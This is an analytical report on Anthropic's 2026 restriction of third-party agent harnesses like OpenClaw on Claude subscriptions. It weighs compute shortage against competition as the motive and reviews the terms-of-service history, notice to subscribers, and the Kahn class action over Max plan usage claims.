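| Codesota's assumption | 2.5% | $200 | 100% |
| Alderson's comparison with open models | 10% | $800 | 25% |
| API margin reported by Fireside Alpha | 15% | $1,200 | 17% |
| Break-even points reported by TechSpot | 25% | $2,000 | 10% |
| Ceiling from Sacra's ratio | 48% | $3,850 | 5% |
| Ceiling from the 30% bundle discount | 70% | $5,600 | 4% |

The rows from 10% to 25% are the most plausible. In those rows, Anthropic loses $600 to $1,800 a month on such a subscriber, which is large but well below the $4,800 that readers inferred from the Forbes figure.

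Most OpenClaw users were probably far below the limit. The agent in the earlier example, which uses $25 worth of tokens a day for a programmer, would cost Anthropic between $75 and $188 a month to serve, less than the $200 fee. Whether Anthropic lost money on the plan would then depend on how much coding the programmer did on the same login. An agent used as heavily as the one that cost c't 3003 about $110 in a day would cost roughly $330 to $820 a month to serve, so Anthropic would lose money even if the owner did nothing else with Claude.

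### When the machines are full

These estimates assume that Anthropic can add computing capacity at its usual cost. According to Strauss and O'Reilly, the company typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its costs in any month are largely fixed. They compare this to an airline that pays for its planes whether or not the seats are full.

An agent's requests cost Anthropic very little when its machines are idle. When they are full, Anthropic has to turn away or slow down another customer to serve the agent, and if that customer uses the API, Anthropic loses the API price. The programmer's agent, which cost at most $188 a month to serve, then costs up to $750 in lost sales. A fully used plan costs Anthropic the full $8,000 only if API customers are waiting to buy every token at list price.

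SemiAnalysis expected a shortage of computing capacity to limit Anthropic's growth, which would make lost sales a real cost. Anthropic could also rent machines at short notice, but Strauss and O'Reilly report that it paid well above its long-term rates to do so. It spent $5 billion on this capacity in the third quarter.

The strongest economic argument for the April rule is that a fully used plan displaces other sales. This applies to any harness, not just OpenClaw. The timing of requests also matters, since an agent that works at a quiet hour displaces far fewer sales than one that works at the busiest.

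### Who covered the difference

In the example, light users cover the heavy users' costs, and that was probably true of Claude plans as well. The price of a plan stayed the same, so each new OpenClaw agent first reduced Anthropic's margin on the plans. Other subscribers would have been worse off only if Anthropic had responded with lower limits, slower service or a higher price.

If the plans as a whole lost money, API customers and investors made up the shortfall. Fireside Alpha reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's annualized revenue comes from the API, where margins are high. But Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when OpenClaw was spreading on Claude plans, so investors were covering part of the company's overall costs.

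The total subsidy can't have been as large as the biggest individual figures suggest. The Next Web gives an estimate of more than 135,000 running copies of OpenClaw in early April. If 135,000 copies each had a $200-a-month Claude plan and used its full limits, at a serving cost of $2,000 a month, they would have cost Anthropic $270 million a month. The published accounts imply that Anthropic spent about $1.1 billion a month on computing and infrastructure in the first quarter, so even this extreme case would be about a quarter of that spending. If a third of the copies ran on such plans and used a fifth of the limits, they would have cost $18 million a month, or less than 2% of the spending, and their users' fees would have covered half of that cost.

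## Whether the motive was capacity or competition

OpenClaw probably used only a small share of Anthropic's computing in April, but even a small share matters to a company that has none to spare. Boris Cherny said Anthropic was in that position. Peter Steinberger suspected that it wanted to shut out an open-source rival. The two explanations lead to different expectations:

| | If Anthropic was short of capacity | If Anthropic was holding back rivals |
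|---|---|---|
| Heavy users of its own tools | Face tighter limits too | Keep their limits |
| Hours when the rule applies | Mainly the busiest | All |
| Its own always-on agents | Held back or limited | Released and included in plans |
| When new computers arrive | The rule loosens | The rule stays |

### Signs of a shortage

On 26 March, eight days before Cherny's announcement, Anthropic made subscribers use up their session limits faster on weekdays between 5 and 11 am Pacific time, but left weekly caps unchanged. Thariq Shihipar wrote on X that about 7% of users would now hit session limits they would not have hit before. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the change affected Pro subscribers most and reached only about 2% of people on the $200 Max plan. The change applied to Anthropic's own apps, so Anthropic did not invent the shortage to justify dropping OpenClaw.

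The same change also shows when computing was short. Only days earlier, as The Letter Two's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem—Until It Isn’t* (2026) points out, Anthropic had advertised a promotion that doubled limits outside those hours. The peak window covers 30 of the week's 168 hours, or 18%. An agent that works evenly around the clock therefore sends 82% of its requests at quieter times. Anthropic could have taken OpenClaw off the plans only at peak hours, but it did so for the whole week. (Quiet hours aren't free, since Anthropic also needs chips to train new models.)

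Anthropic's service was also failing fairly often. *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), a notice on Anthropic's status page, describes errors on 25 March that started at about 8 am Pacific time and came back twice. A second notice, *Elevated errors on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026), covers just over an hour of errors around midday on 3 April, the day of Cherny's post. But errors on 31 March began at 1:33 am Pacific time, so they are hard to attribute to the morning rush. The notices don't give the causes.

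Some complaints that spring had nothing to do with capacity. In late April, Anthropic traced Claude Code's poor performance to three engineering mistakes, though Fortune (2026) expected the admission to add to speculation about a capacity shortage.

On 20 April, Anthropic announced a deal with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity. It wrote that consumer growth had hurt reliability and performance for free, Pro, Max and Team users, especially at peak hours. Its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025.

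In early May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had planned for tenfold growth but grew 80-fold in the first quarter, on an annualized basis. He called this "the reason we have had difficulties with compute" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The article's headline, *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, makes the growth sound larger than it was because it leaves out that the rate is annualized. If Amodei meant compound growth, revenue and usage roughly tripled in the quarter (3⁴ ≈ 80), which is close to the rise in revenue from $9 billion to $30 billion. Tenfold annual growth would have multiplied them by about 1.8, so Anthropic ended the quarter with about 70% more demand than it had planned for.

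On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* puts this at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia processors, available within the month. Anthropic had signed larger deals, but the 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom, for example, would only begin to arrive in 2027. The same day, it made three changes:

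- It doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans.
- It removed the peak-hour reduction on Claude Code for Pro and Max.
- It raised the API's rate limits for Opus models.

An analyst told Fortune that the deal could bring SpaceX $3 billion to $4 billion a year. Anthropic is unlikely to have agreed to pay that much for computers it didn't need, especially to a competitor run by Elon Musk, who had called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil".

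The shortage was real, but Anthropic's offers in April are odd for a company with no capacity left. It gave subscribers free credit and sold them extra usage at a discount, so OpenClaw could keep using the same Anthropic servers if the subscriber paid. Anthropic was short of computing to sell at the subscription price but still willing to sell more at close to the API price.

### Anthropic's own always-on agents

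In the weeks before the April rule, Anthropic released several features that did part of OpenClaw's job.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 January | Cowork, an agent for office work, opens to Max subscribers |
| 14 February | Steinberger announces that he is joining OpenAI |
| 17 March | Dispatch lets people give Cowork tasks from a phone |
| 20 March | Channels connects Claude Code to Telegram and Discord |
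| 23 March | Claude can operate the user's computer, and Dispatch reaches Claude Code |
| 3 April | Cherny announces the rule on third-party tools |
| 14 April | Routines lets Claude Code run on a schedule on Anthropic's servers |

Cowork is the weakest evidence that Anthropic was copying OpenClaw. It launched when OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, written on launch day, Willison (2026) described Cowork as a development of Claude Code, which he already considered a general agent.

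Dispatch and Channels came much closer to OpenClaw. The Harvard research institute D3 presents Dispatch as OpenClaw's idea rebuilt for business leaders. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) suggests, among other uses, having Claude check email every morning while the user is away. When Channels came out, VentureBeat quoted the YouTuber Matthew Berman as saying, "They've BUILT OpenClaw."

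Anthropic accepted unattended agents on its plans when it had built them. With Channels, a subscriber can message Claude Code from Telegram and get the answer there. On its Channels page, Anthropic told users who wanted an always-on setup to keep Claude Code running in the background. According to the April version of that page, Channels required a Claude login and did not accept API keys. After 4 April, a Max subscriber could therefore leave Anthropic's agent waiting for Telegram messages at no extra charge, while the same arrangement through OpenClaw's direct login cost extra. Channels was probably cheaper to run, though, because it called the model only when a message or other event arrived, not every half hour.

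In an interview that Semafor published on the day of Cherny's announcement, Anthropic's commercial chief, Paul Smith, was asked whether customers wanted the company to make its own OpenClaw, and he said they did. He declined to discuss future products but pointed to Dispatch. *Anthropic eyes its own version of OpenClaw* (Jones, 2026) presents a more direct competitor as a matter of time. Anthropic therefore knew it was competing for OpenClaw's users when it made OpenClaw more expensive for them to use.

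Anthropic introduced routines eleven days later. They count against plan limits like interactive work, according to Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026), but Anthropic also capped them at 5 runs a day on Pro, 15 on Max and 25 on Team and Enterprise. Further runs need extra usage. At the hourly setting, OpenClaw's heartbeat woke the agent 24 times a day, so a Max subscriber would have had to pay more to match it with routines. The caps are consistent with a concern about computing capacity, since Anthropic limited its own product too. But it could have given OpenClaw the same daily allowance instead of none.

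Anthropic began blocking third-party harnesses on 9 January, five weeks before Steinberger announced his move to OpenAI. His move therefore can't have started the policy, though it may have made Anthropic less willing to compromise. Cherny was also helping to repair OpenClaw's caching in early April, which suggests he wasn't trying to destroy it.

Anthropic's earlier disputes over access to Claude strengthen the case for a competitive motive. VentureBeat described a pattern going back to June 2025, when Anthropic gave the code editor Windsurf less than a week's notice before cutting off nearly all its direct access to Claude. Windsurf restored that access for its paying users some weeks later. In August 2025, Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to the API, saying that OpenAI had broken its rules on competing products. On 19 March 2026, OpenCode's Dax Raad removed the Claude subscription login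 from the program in a change titled "anthropic legal requests", according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*. OpenCode had been imitating Claude Code, so Anthropic had grounds to object regardless of capacity. But Anthropic had been restricting competitors for months before it gave capacity as the reason.

### What other companies did

OpenAI took the opposite approach. Around February, it made deals with OpenCode, OpenHands and RooCode that let people use Codex subscriptions in those programs. In May it opened ChatGPT subscriptions to OpenClaw. The Next Web calculated that someone could run an agent on GPT-5.4 for $23 a month ($20 for ChatGPT Plus and $3 for hosting). It compared the policy to the way phone companies subsidise handsets to win subscribers.

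OpenAI also tried to profit from the anger at Anthropic. In May, when Anthropic announced its plan for a separate programmatic credit, Altman offered new business customers two free months of Codex, Axios reported. OpenAI backed the offer with a one-click tool for moving from rival products, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic Coding War* (2026). Anthropic responded within hours by raising Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% until 13 July. Evidently it could find more computing capacity when it risked losing programmers.

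OpenAI's policy still holds in late 2026, with limits. In August, OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex allowances and found that many of the affected users were sharing subscriptions through sub2api, software that turns a subscription into API access. IT之家's *OpenAI 回应 Codex 使用限制* (2026) reported that reselling or sharing subscriptions this way triggers OpenAI's fraud controls. DoNews' *OpenAI回应Codex限额异常* (2026) reported that people who signed in with ChatGPT in outside programs such as Pi and OpenCode were unaffected.

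In November, OpenAI emailed subscribers that it had been undercounting some requests and that they would now reach their limits sooner at the same price. Yajush Gupta (2026), in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*, complained that the email gave no figures. The correction applied to particular models, whichever program people used them in. A company can therefore ration computing regardless of who made the program.

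By May, OpenClaw was running OpenAI's models through Codex, OpenAI's own harness, much as it runs Claude through Claude Code. This gives OpenAI some of the same control that Anthropic has. But OpenAI also allows direct use. Zed lets people sign in with a ChatGPT account and run OpenAI's models in Zed's own agent, with the usage they would get in Codex. Anthropic bills use through that kind of direct login separately.

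Google acted more like Anthropic. According to one programmer's account, *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, Google restricted the accounts of some AI Ultra subscribers who had connected Gemini through OpenClaw, without warning them, between 12 and 14 February. If the dates are right, Google started before Steinberger announced his new job, so it was not reacting to that news. It is unclear whether the restrictions still apply.

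Several Chinese companies still welcome this kind of use. OpenClaw's current documentation lists Qwen Cloud (from Alibaba), MiniMax and Z.AI's GLM as subscription options, along with OpenAI's Codex. Steinberger named MiniMax and Alibaba in April, so their support has lasted at least seven months.

These policies are weak evidence of which motive Anthropic had, because OpenAI and the Chinese companies could gain customers through OpenClaw, while Anthropic already had them. Axios attributed Anthropic's stricter rules both to its popularity with the programmers who use agents most and to its trouble getting enough computing power. Claude's popularity reduced Anthropic's need for outside programs to attract subscribers and also raised the cost of supporting those programs.

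### The rule loosened too early

Shortage alone does not seem to explain the policy, because Anthropic eased it while capacity was short and tightened it after arranging for more. OpenClaw regained its route through Claude Code within days of the April deadline, about a month before the SpaceX deal, while Anthropic was still apologising for poor service at peak hours. One week after announcing the deal, Anthropic said it would stop letting programmatic use draw on plan limits.

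Both steps can be explained without assuming that Anthropic wanted to hinder competitors. Work sent through Claude Code can use Anthropic's caching arrangements, so the April concession may have cost the company little. Anthropic also had other plans for the SpaceX capacity. Amodei said at the conference that the deal was intended to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic raised only the Claude Code limits for subscribers, so the new capacity went first to people using its own harness.

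Anthropic's service was no more reliable around the pause on 15 June either. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History*, an outside tracker that collects Anthropic's status notices, counts 49 incidents in April, 41 in May, 48 in June and 54 in July, then 26 in August and 13 in September. Anthropic had at least one incident open 52% of the time in June, compared with 6% in April. These figures include minor faults and software bugs, so they are a poor measure of spare capacity, but they give no sign that the strain had eased by the pause.

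Fear of losing developers better explains what Anthropic did in June, when OpenAI was offering developers free months and critics of the May plan were threatening to leave. The October credits fit both explanations. A company very short of computing capacity would be slow to give usage away, so the credits may mean the shortage had eased, but they were also useful for keeping programmers who might otherwise have gone to OpenAI.

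Direct logins apparently still draw on extra usage in December. The April rule has therefore outlasted the peak-hour limits by seven months, even if it was meant as a temporary response to a shortage. Anthropic may still be short of computing capacity, since it was renting expensive computing at short notice as late as the third quarter. But it has raised the limits on its own harness several times while keeping this rule.

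### How both motives can be true

Cherny's announcement already combined capacity and competition. Axios quoted him as saying that capacity was "a resource we manage thoughtfully" and that Anthropic was putting customers of its own products and API first. A shortage forces a company to turn some use away, but the company still chooses whose use to restrict.

Suppose two subscribers each pay $200 a month, one using Claude Code and the other OpenClaw, and each uses computing that normally costs Anthropic $150. Suppose the Claude Code user also provides $100 a month in feedback and future sales, while the OpenClaw user provides nothing extra. Anthropic then gains $150 from the first and $50 from the second, so it has reason to keep both. If demand rises until other customers would pay $250 for the same computing, Anthropic still gains $50 by serving the Claude Code user instead of them, but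 loses $50 by serving the OpenClaw user, so it stops covering OpenClaw.

In this example, Anthropic would have left OpenClaw alone if it had had ample computing capacity, and would have treated the two subscribers alike if it had gained nothing extra from Claude Code. Cherny could truthfully say that capacity forced the change, and Steinberger could also be right that Anthropic favoured its own product. The figures are invented, but the record fits a combination of the two motives better than either alone. The shortage explains why Anthropic acted that spring, but not why the rule covered a harness like Pi, which uses little compute, or why it applied during off-peak hours.

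Anthropic has the data that would show how much each motive counted. The most useful would be subscribers' hourly token use in each harness in March. If OpenClaw took a large share of the computing between 5 and 11 am, removing it was a sensible way to relieve the peak, but if it took only 1% or 2%, the rule freed little capacity in those hours.

Another way to test the rule would be for Anthropic to compare the cost of serving OpenClaw users with the cost of serving Claude Code users who used the same share of their weekly allowance. If OpenClaw users cost much more, Anthropic had an engineering reason to charge them differently, but if the costs were similar, it was charging them for their choice of program.

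Internal documents would be the best evidence of Anthropic's motive. They might show whether the company considered restricting all unattended use, or only use at peak hours, and why it rejected those options. They might also include an estimate of how many processors the rule would free, which would suggest a capacity motive, or a forecast of how many OpenClaw users would switch to Channels or Cowork, which would suggest a competitive one.

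## What subscribers had been promised

Anthropic had never given subscribers a written right to use their plan limits in any program. It did not clearly deny them that right until February 2026, and its staff then immediately softened the message.

### The clause on automated access

HEAL Security's *Anthropic Officially Ends Claude Subscriptions for Third-Party Tools Like OpenClaw* (2026), a republished news report, says the prohibition was in place by February 2024. Anthropic's *Terms of Service* (2023), effective 6 September 2023, already barred people from using its services "through automated or non-human means, whether through a bot, script, or otherwise", except through its APIs. The same document sets the minimum term for Claude Pro, so the rule covered paid plans from that date.

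Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024) added an exception for automated access "where we otherwise explicitly permit it". The 2025 version, which was in force when Boris Cherny made his announcement, repeats the clause word for word.

None of the three versions mentions harnesses or subscription logins. The clause covers how someone uses Claude, regardless of who wrote the program. Anthropic did not release Claude Code until 2025, so it probably wrote the clause with scripts that operated the chat website in mind.

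The clause clearly covers an OpenClaw agent that starts on its own at three in the morning to check its owner's email. It is much less clear whether it covers a programmer who types every instruction into OpenCode. The programmer starts that work, but OpenCode then sends most of the requests, and Claude Code works the same way with Anthropic's permission. A script that calls `claude -p` is plainly automated access, and subscribers may run one only because Anthropic offers the command for that purpose.

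So the 12 Grams of Carbon developer, who said that the terms had never allowed a Claude Code login in other programs, was right about unattended agents. The terms alone don't make clear whether a login was allowed in a harness that a person was operating directly. They acknowledge that people may use Claude "in connection with third-party content, services, or integrations", at their own risk, but don't list which ones Anthropic accepts. The terms also forbid bypassing Anthropic's protective measures, which was a separate problem for OpenCode because it had been imitating Claude Code.

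### A rule addressed to developers

The Agent SDK documentation was the first text to deal directly with plan limits in outside products. In a copy from November 2025, Anthropic wrote that third-party developers could not "apply Claude.ai rate limits for their products" unless it approved this beforehand. The rule included agents built on the SDK, and Anthropic told developers to use API keys.

A subscriber who found this page would have learned that Peter Steinberger needed Anthropic's approval to offer OpenClaw on Claude plans, but could not have checked there whether he had it. The rule's wording restricts what developers may do with their products, though a lawyer might argue that it also bound subscribers, because the consumer terms require them to follow any guidelines or supplemental terms that Anthropic posts on its services. Subscribers were unlikely to read the page, since it was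 technical documentation for people building agents. Someone installing OpenClaw was more likely to read its README, which recommended a Pro or Max subscription.

### February's two messages

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Claude Code documentation, stating that using a subscriber's credential "in any other product, tool, or service", including the Agent SDK, violated the consumer terms. HEAL Security describes this as a formal revision of the terms, but the October 2025 terms stayed in force, and Anthropic had changed a page interpreting them. Under that page's wording, an OpenClaw user was breaking the rules, and so was a subscriber who had written a private agent with Anthropic's own Agent SDK.

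Anthropic then played the change down. Thariq Shihipar explained that personal use and local experiments were fine, and that people building a business on the SDK should use an API key, according to Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*. The company told people who asked, "Nothing changes around how customers have been using their account". It said that it would not cancel accounts and that it had only made existing language consistent across its pages. (The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* mentions reports that some users had already found their accounts disabled.)

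That statement could be read in two ways. Someone who had studied the documentation could take it to mean that other tools had always been off limits and still were, while someone who had been running OpenClaw for a month could take it as permission to continue, since that was how they had been using their account. Declining to punish people for something is different from allowing it, but the assurance about cancellations made the permissive reading more attractive.

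The page and the employee's post contradicted each other about the SDK. The terms allow automated access where Anthropic explicitly permits it, and a public post on X by a member of the Claude Code team looks like explicit permission. But the terms also define the whole agreement as the terms and whatever they expressly incorporate, and they don't incorporate the post. A subscriber who read everything available in February might still not have known whether the rules allowed a home-made agent. One Reddit user wrote that Anthropic had "somehow made this even more unclear than before". Another regretted spending two months building a tool around Claude.

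### What months of tolerance suggested

HEAL Security's claim that enforcement had been lax for years may be true of the clause on automation, but it can't be true of OpenClaw, which was little more than four months old when Anthropic took it off the plans. The January block had interrupted even that short period, and anyone who saw its error message had good reason to think the arrangement might not last.

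Still, Anthropic knew about OpenClaw, since its lawyers had dealt with Steinberger over the name. Subscribers who used it could fairly conclude that Anthropic tolerated this. But under the "No waiver" section of both the 2024 and 2025 terms, Anthropic can delay enforcing a provision without losing the right to enforce it later.

In March, subscribers had no promise that OpenClaw would keep working on their plans, but Anthropic had recently told them that nothing was changing, and they had little reason to expect the arrangement to end suddenly.

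### The rule as it reads now

Anthropic has since removed the sentence that barred subscribers from using their login in any other tool. Its current page instead forbids developers to offer a Claude login in their own applications, send requests through their users' plan credentials, or "collect, store, or intermediate" those credentials. Subscribers may still sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code through Anthropic's own sign-in process.

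In February the page listed the Agent SDK among the forbidden uses, but the current version says that the advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage of Claude Code and the Agent SDK". The new wording is much easier for a subscriber to follow, but Anthropic doesn't define "ordinary". If an OpenClaw agent uses Claude Code all night, it is using permitted software, but Anthropic could still decide that the amount or pattern of use was not ordinary. Anthropic also reserves the right to enforce these restrictions without prior notice, so subscribers could face another sudden cut-off.

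### Less than a day's notice

Cherny announced the change on Good Friday. People who had left an agent in charge of their email had to notice the news, understand the new billing and choose a replacement during a holiday.

The October 2025 terms set different rules for different kinds of change, so how Anthropic made this one affected how much warning it had to give.

| Kind of change | What the terms provide | What Anthropic did in April |
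|---|---|---|
| A higher subscription fee | 30 days' notice, and no increase during a period already paid for | Left the fee alone |
| Additional fees | A chance to review and accept them first | Charged only people who turned on extra usage |
| Different features in a plan | No guarantee that any feature will stay | Stopped covering third-party harnesses |
| The end of a service | An effort to give "reasonable advance notice", except in urgent situations | Gave less than a day |
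| The end of a subscription, with no breach by the customer | A refund for the unused part, if bought on Anthropic's website | Ended no subscriptions, but offered refunds |

Anthropic probably kept to these terms. It can say that it changed what the plans included, which the terms let it do at any time without notice. But for someone who subscribed mainly to run OpenClaw, the change had the same effect as a large price rise, and a price rise would have come with a month's notice.

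The terms allow short notice in urgent situations, such as abuse or problems in operating the service, and Anthropic described the strain on its systems as serious. Steinberger's statement that he and Dave Morin had won a week's delay makes the urgency harder to believe. Heise also reports their attempt and calls it unsuccessful, but Steinberger is the only source for the delay.

If he is right, Anthropic had meant to act around 28 March and then held off for a week without warning its customers. It could have announced the later date at the start of that week. At worst, customers would probably have rushed to use OpenClaw while their plans still covered it, and the weekly caps would have limited that. Cherny explained the change as long-term planning. "We want to be intentional in managing our growth", he wrote, according to The Decoder. That is a reason to change the plans, but not to do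 it by the next day.

Anthropic offered more compensation than its terms required. The terms make payments non-refundable in most cases, but Anthropic offered a full refund to individual subscribers who wanted to leave. That was fair to someone who used the plan only for OpenClaw. It was less help to the programmer in the earlier example, who also needed Claude Code and would have had to give it up to get the refund. The one-time credit in effect gave that person about eight days to find another arrangement, compared with the 30 days a fee increase would have given.

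Neither remedy compensated people for the hours they spent moving their agents, and those hours were part of what had angered the blogger rogs. Subscribers' strongest complaint is the one about notice, because it holds even if Anthropic was entitled to make the change and really was short of capacity.

European subscribers had slightly more protection. The version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* for the European Economic Area and Switzerland contains the same clause on automation but also preserves consumers' statutory rights, including the right to a service that matches its description. This right would help an OpenClaw user only if Anthropic had described the plan as covering outside tools. New subscribers there could also cancel within 14 days without giving a reason, though Anthropic could keep part of the fee for the time they had used.

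### The lawsuit over the Max plan

A class action against Anthropic that people sometimes mention alongside OpenClaw concerns how much use the Max plans provide. Lawyers for Karl Kahn, a subscriber in Washington, DC, filed *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC Complaint* (2026) in federal court in San Francisco on 14 June. Engadget's *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms*, following The Verge, reported a new suit filed on 8 September. That filing appears to be a later stage of Kahn's case, since tbreak describes an expanded complaint.

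Kahn objects to three claims on Anthropic's sales pages: that Max 5x gave "5x" the usage of Pro, that Max 20x gave "20x", and that the larger plan saved buyers 50%. His main evidence is a set of emails that Anthropic sent in July 2025, when it announced weekly caps. Subscribers to each plan got an email about their own plan only, so none of them could easily compare the figures. Kahn's lawyers put the estimates for the Sonnet 4 model side by side:

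| Plan | Expected hours a week | Multiple of Pro | Advertised multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | 40–80 | 1 | 1 |
| Max 5x | 140–280 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Max 20x | 240–480 | 6 | 20 |

The totals can exceed the 168 hours in a week because a subscriber can run several copies of Claude Code at once. For the more capable Opus 4, the estimates were 15 to 35 hours a week on the $100 plan and 24 to 40 on the $200 plan. Subscribers who paid twice as much therefore got between 1.1 and 1.6 times as much Opus, which is hard to reconcile with a 50% saving.

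The advertised multiples may have been accurate for a five-hour session but misleading for a week. Kahn found that using up one session took 15% of his weekly allowance on Max 20x, so seven such sessions would exceed it. Anthropic's help page compares the plans by session, but buyers did not have to visit it before paying. The complaint argues that an ordinary customer would take "20x more usage" to mean twenty times as much over a month, or at least a week.

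The July 2025 figures may be out of date. SemiAnalysis's June 2026 estimates of the three plans' monthly allowances are in the exact ratio 1 to 5 to 20. That could be because Anthropic had changed the weekly caps to match the multiples it advertised, or because someone had calculated the smaller estimates from those multiples.

Kahn is suing on behalf of everyone in the United States who bought a Max plan on Anthropic's website or desktop app since 9 April 2025. The claims include false advertising and breach of contract, and Kahn's lawyers ask for damages or restitution and an order to stop the advertising. In September, Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had "never promised" fixed amounts of use, as Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* reported.

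Magistrate Judge Alex Tse granted part of that request and refused the rest on 6 November, according to the docket entry for the *Order on Motion to Dismiss* from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reported that he found the advertising "plausibly misleading", which was enough to let the case continue. At this stage a judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so the ruling is not a finding that Anthropic misled anyone.

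The June complaint does not mention OpenClaw or any other third-party harness. Kahn bought the $200 plan on 21 April, more than two weeks after the April rule took effect, and used it for Claude Code. If he wins, the court may decide how much usage "20x" should have meant, but that would not give subscribers a right to use their allowance in another company's program.
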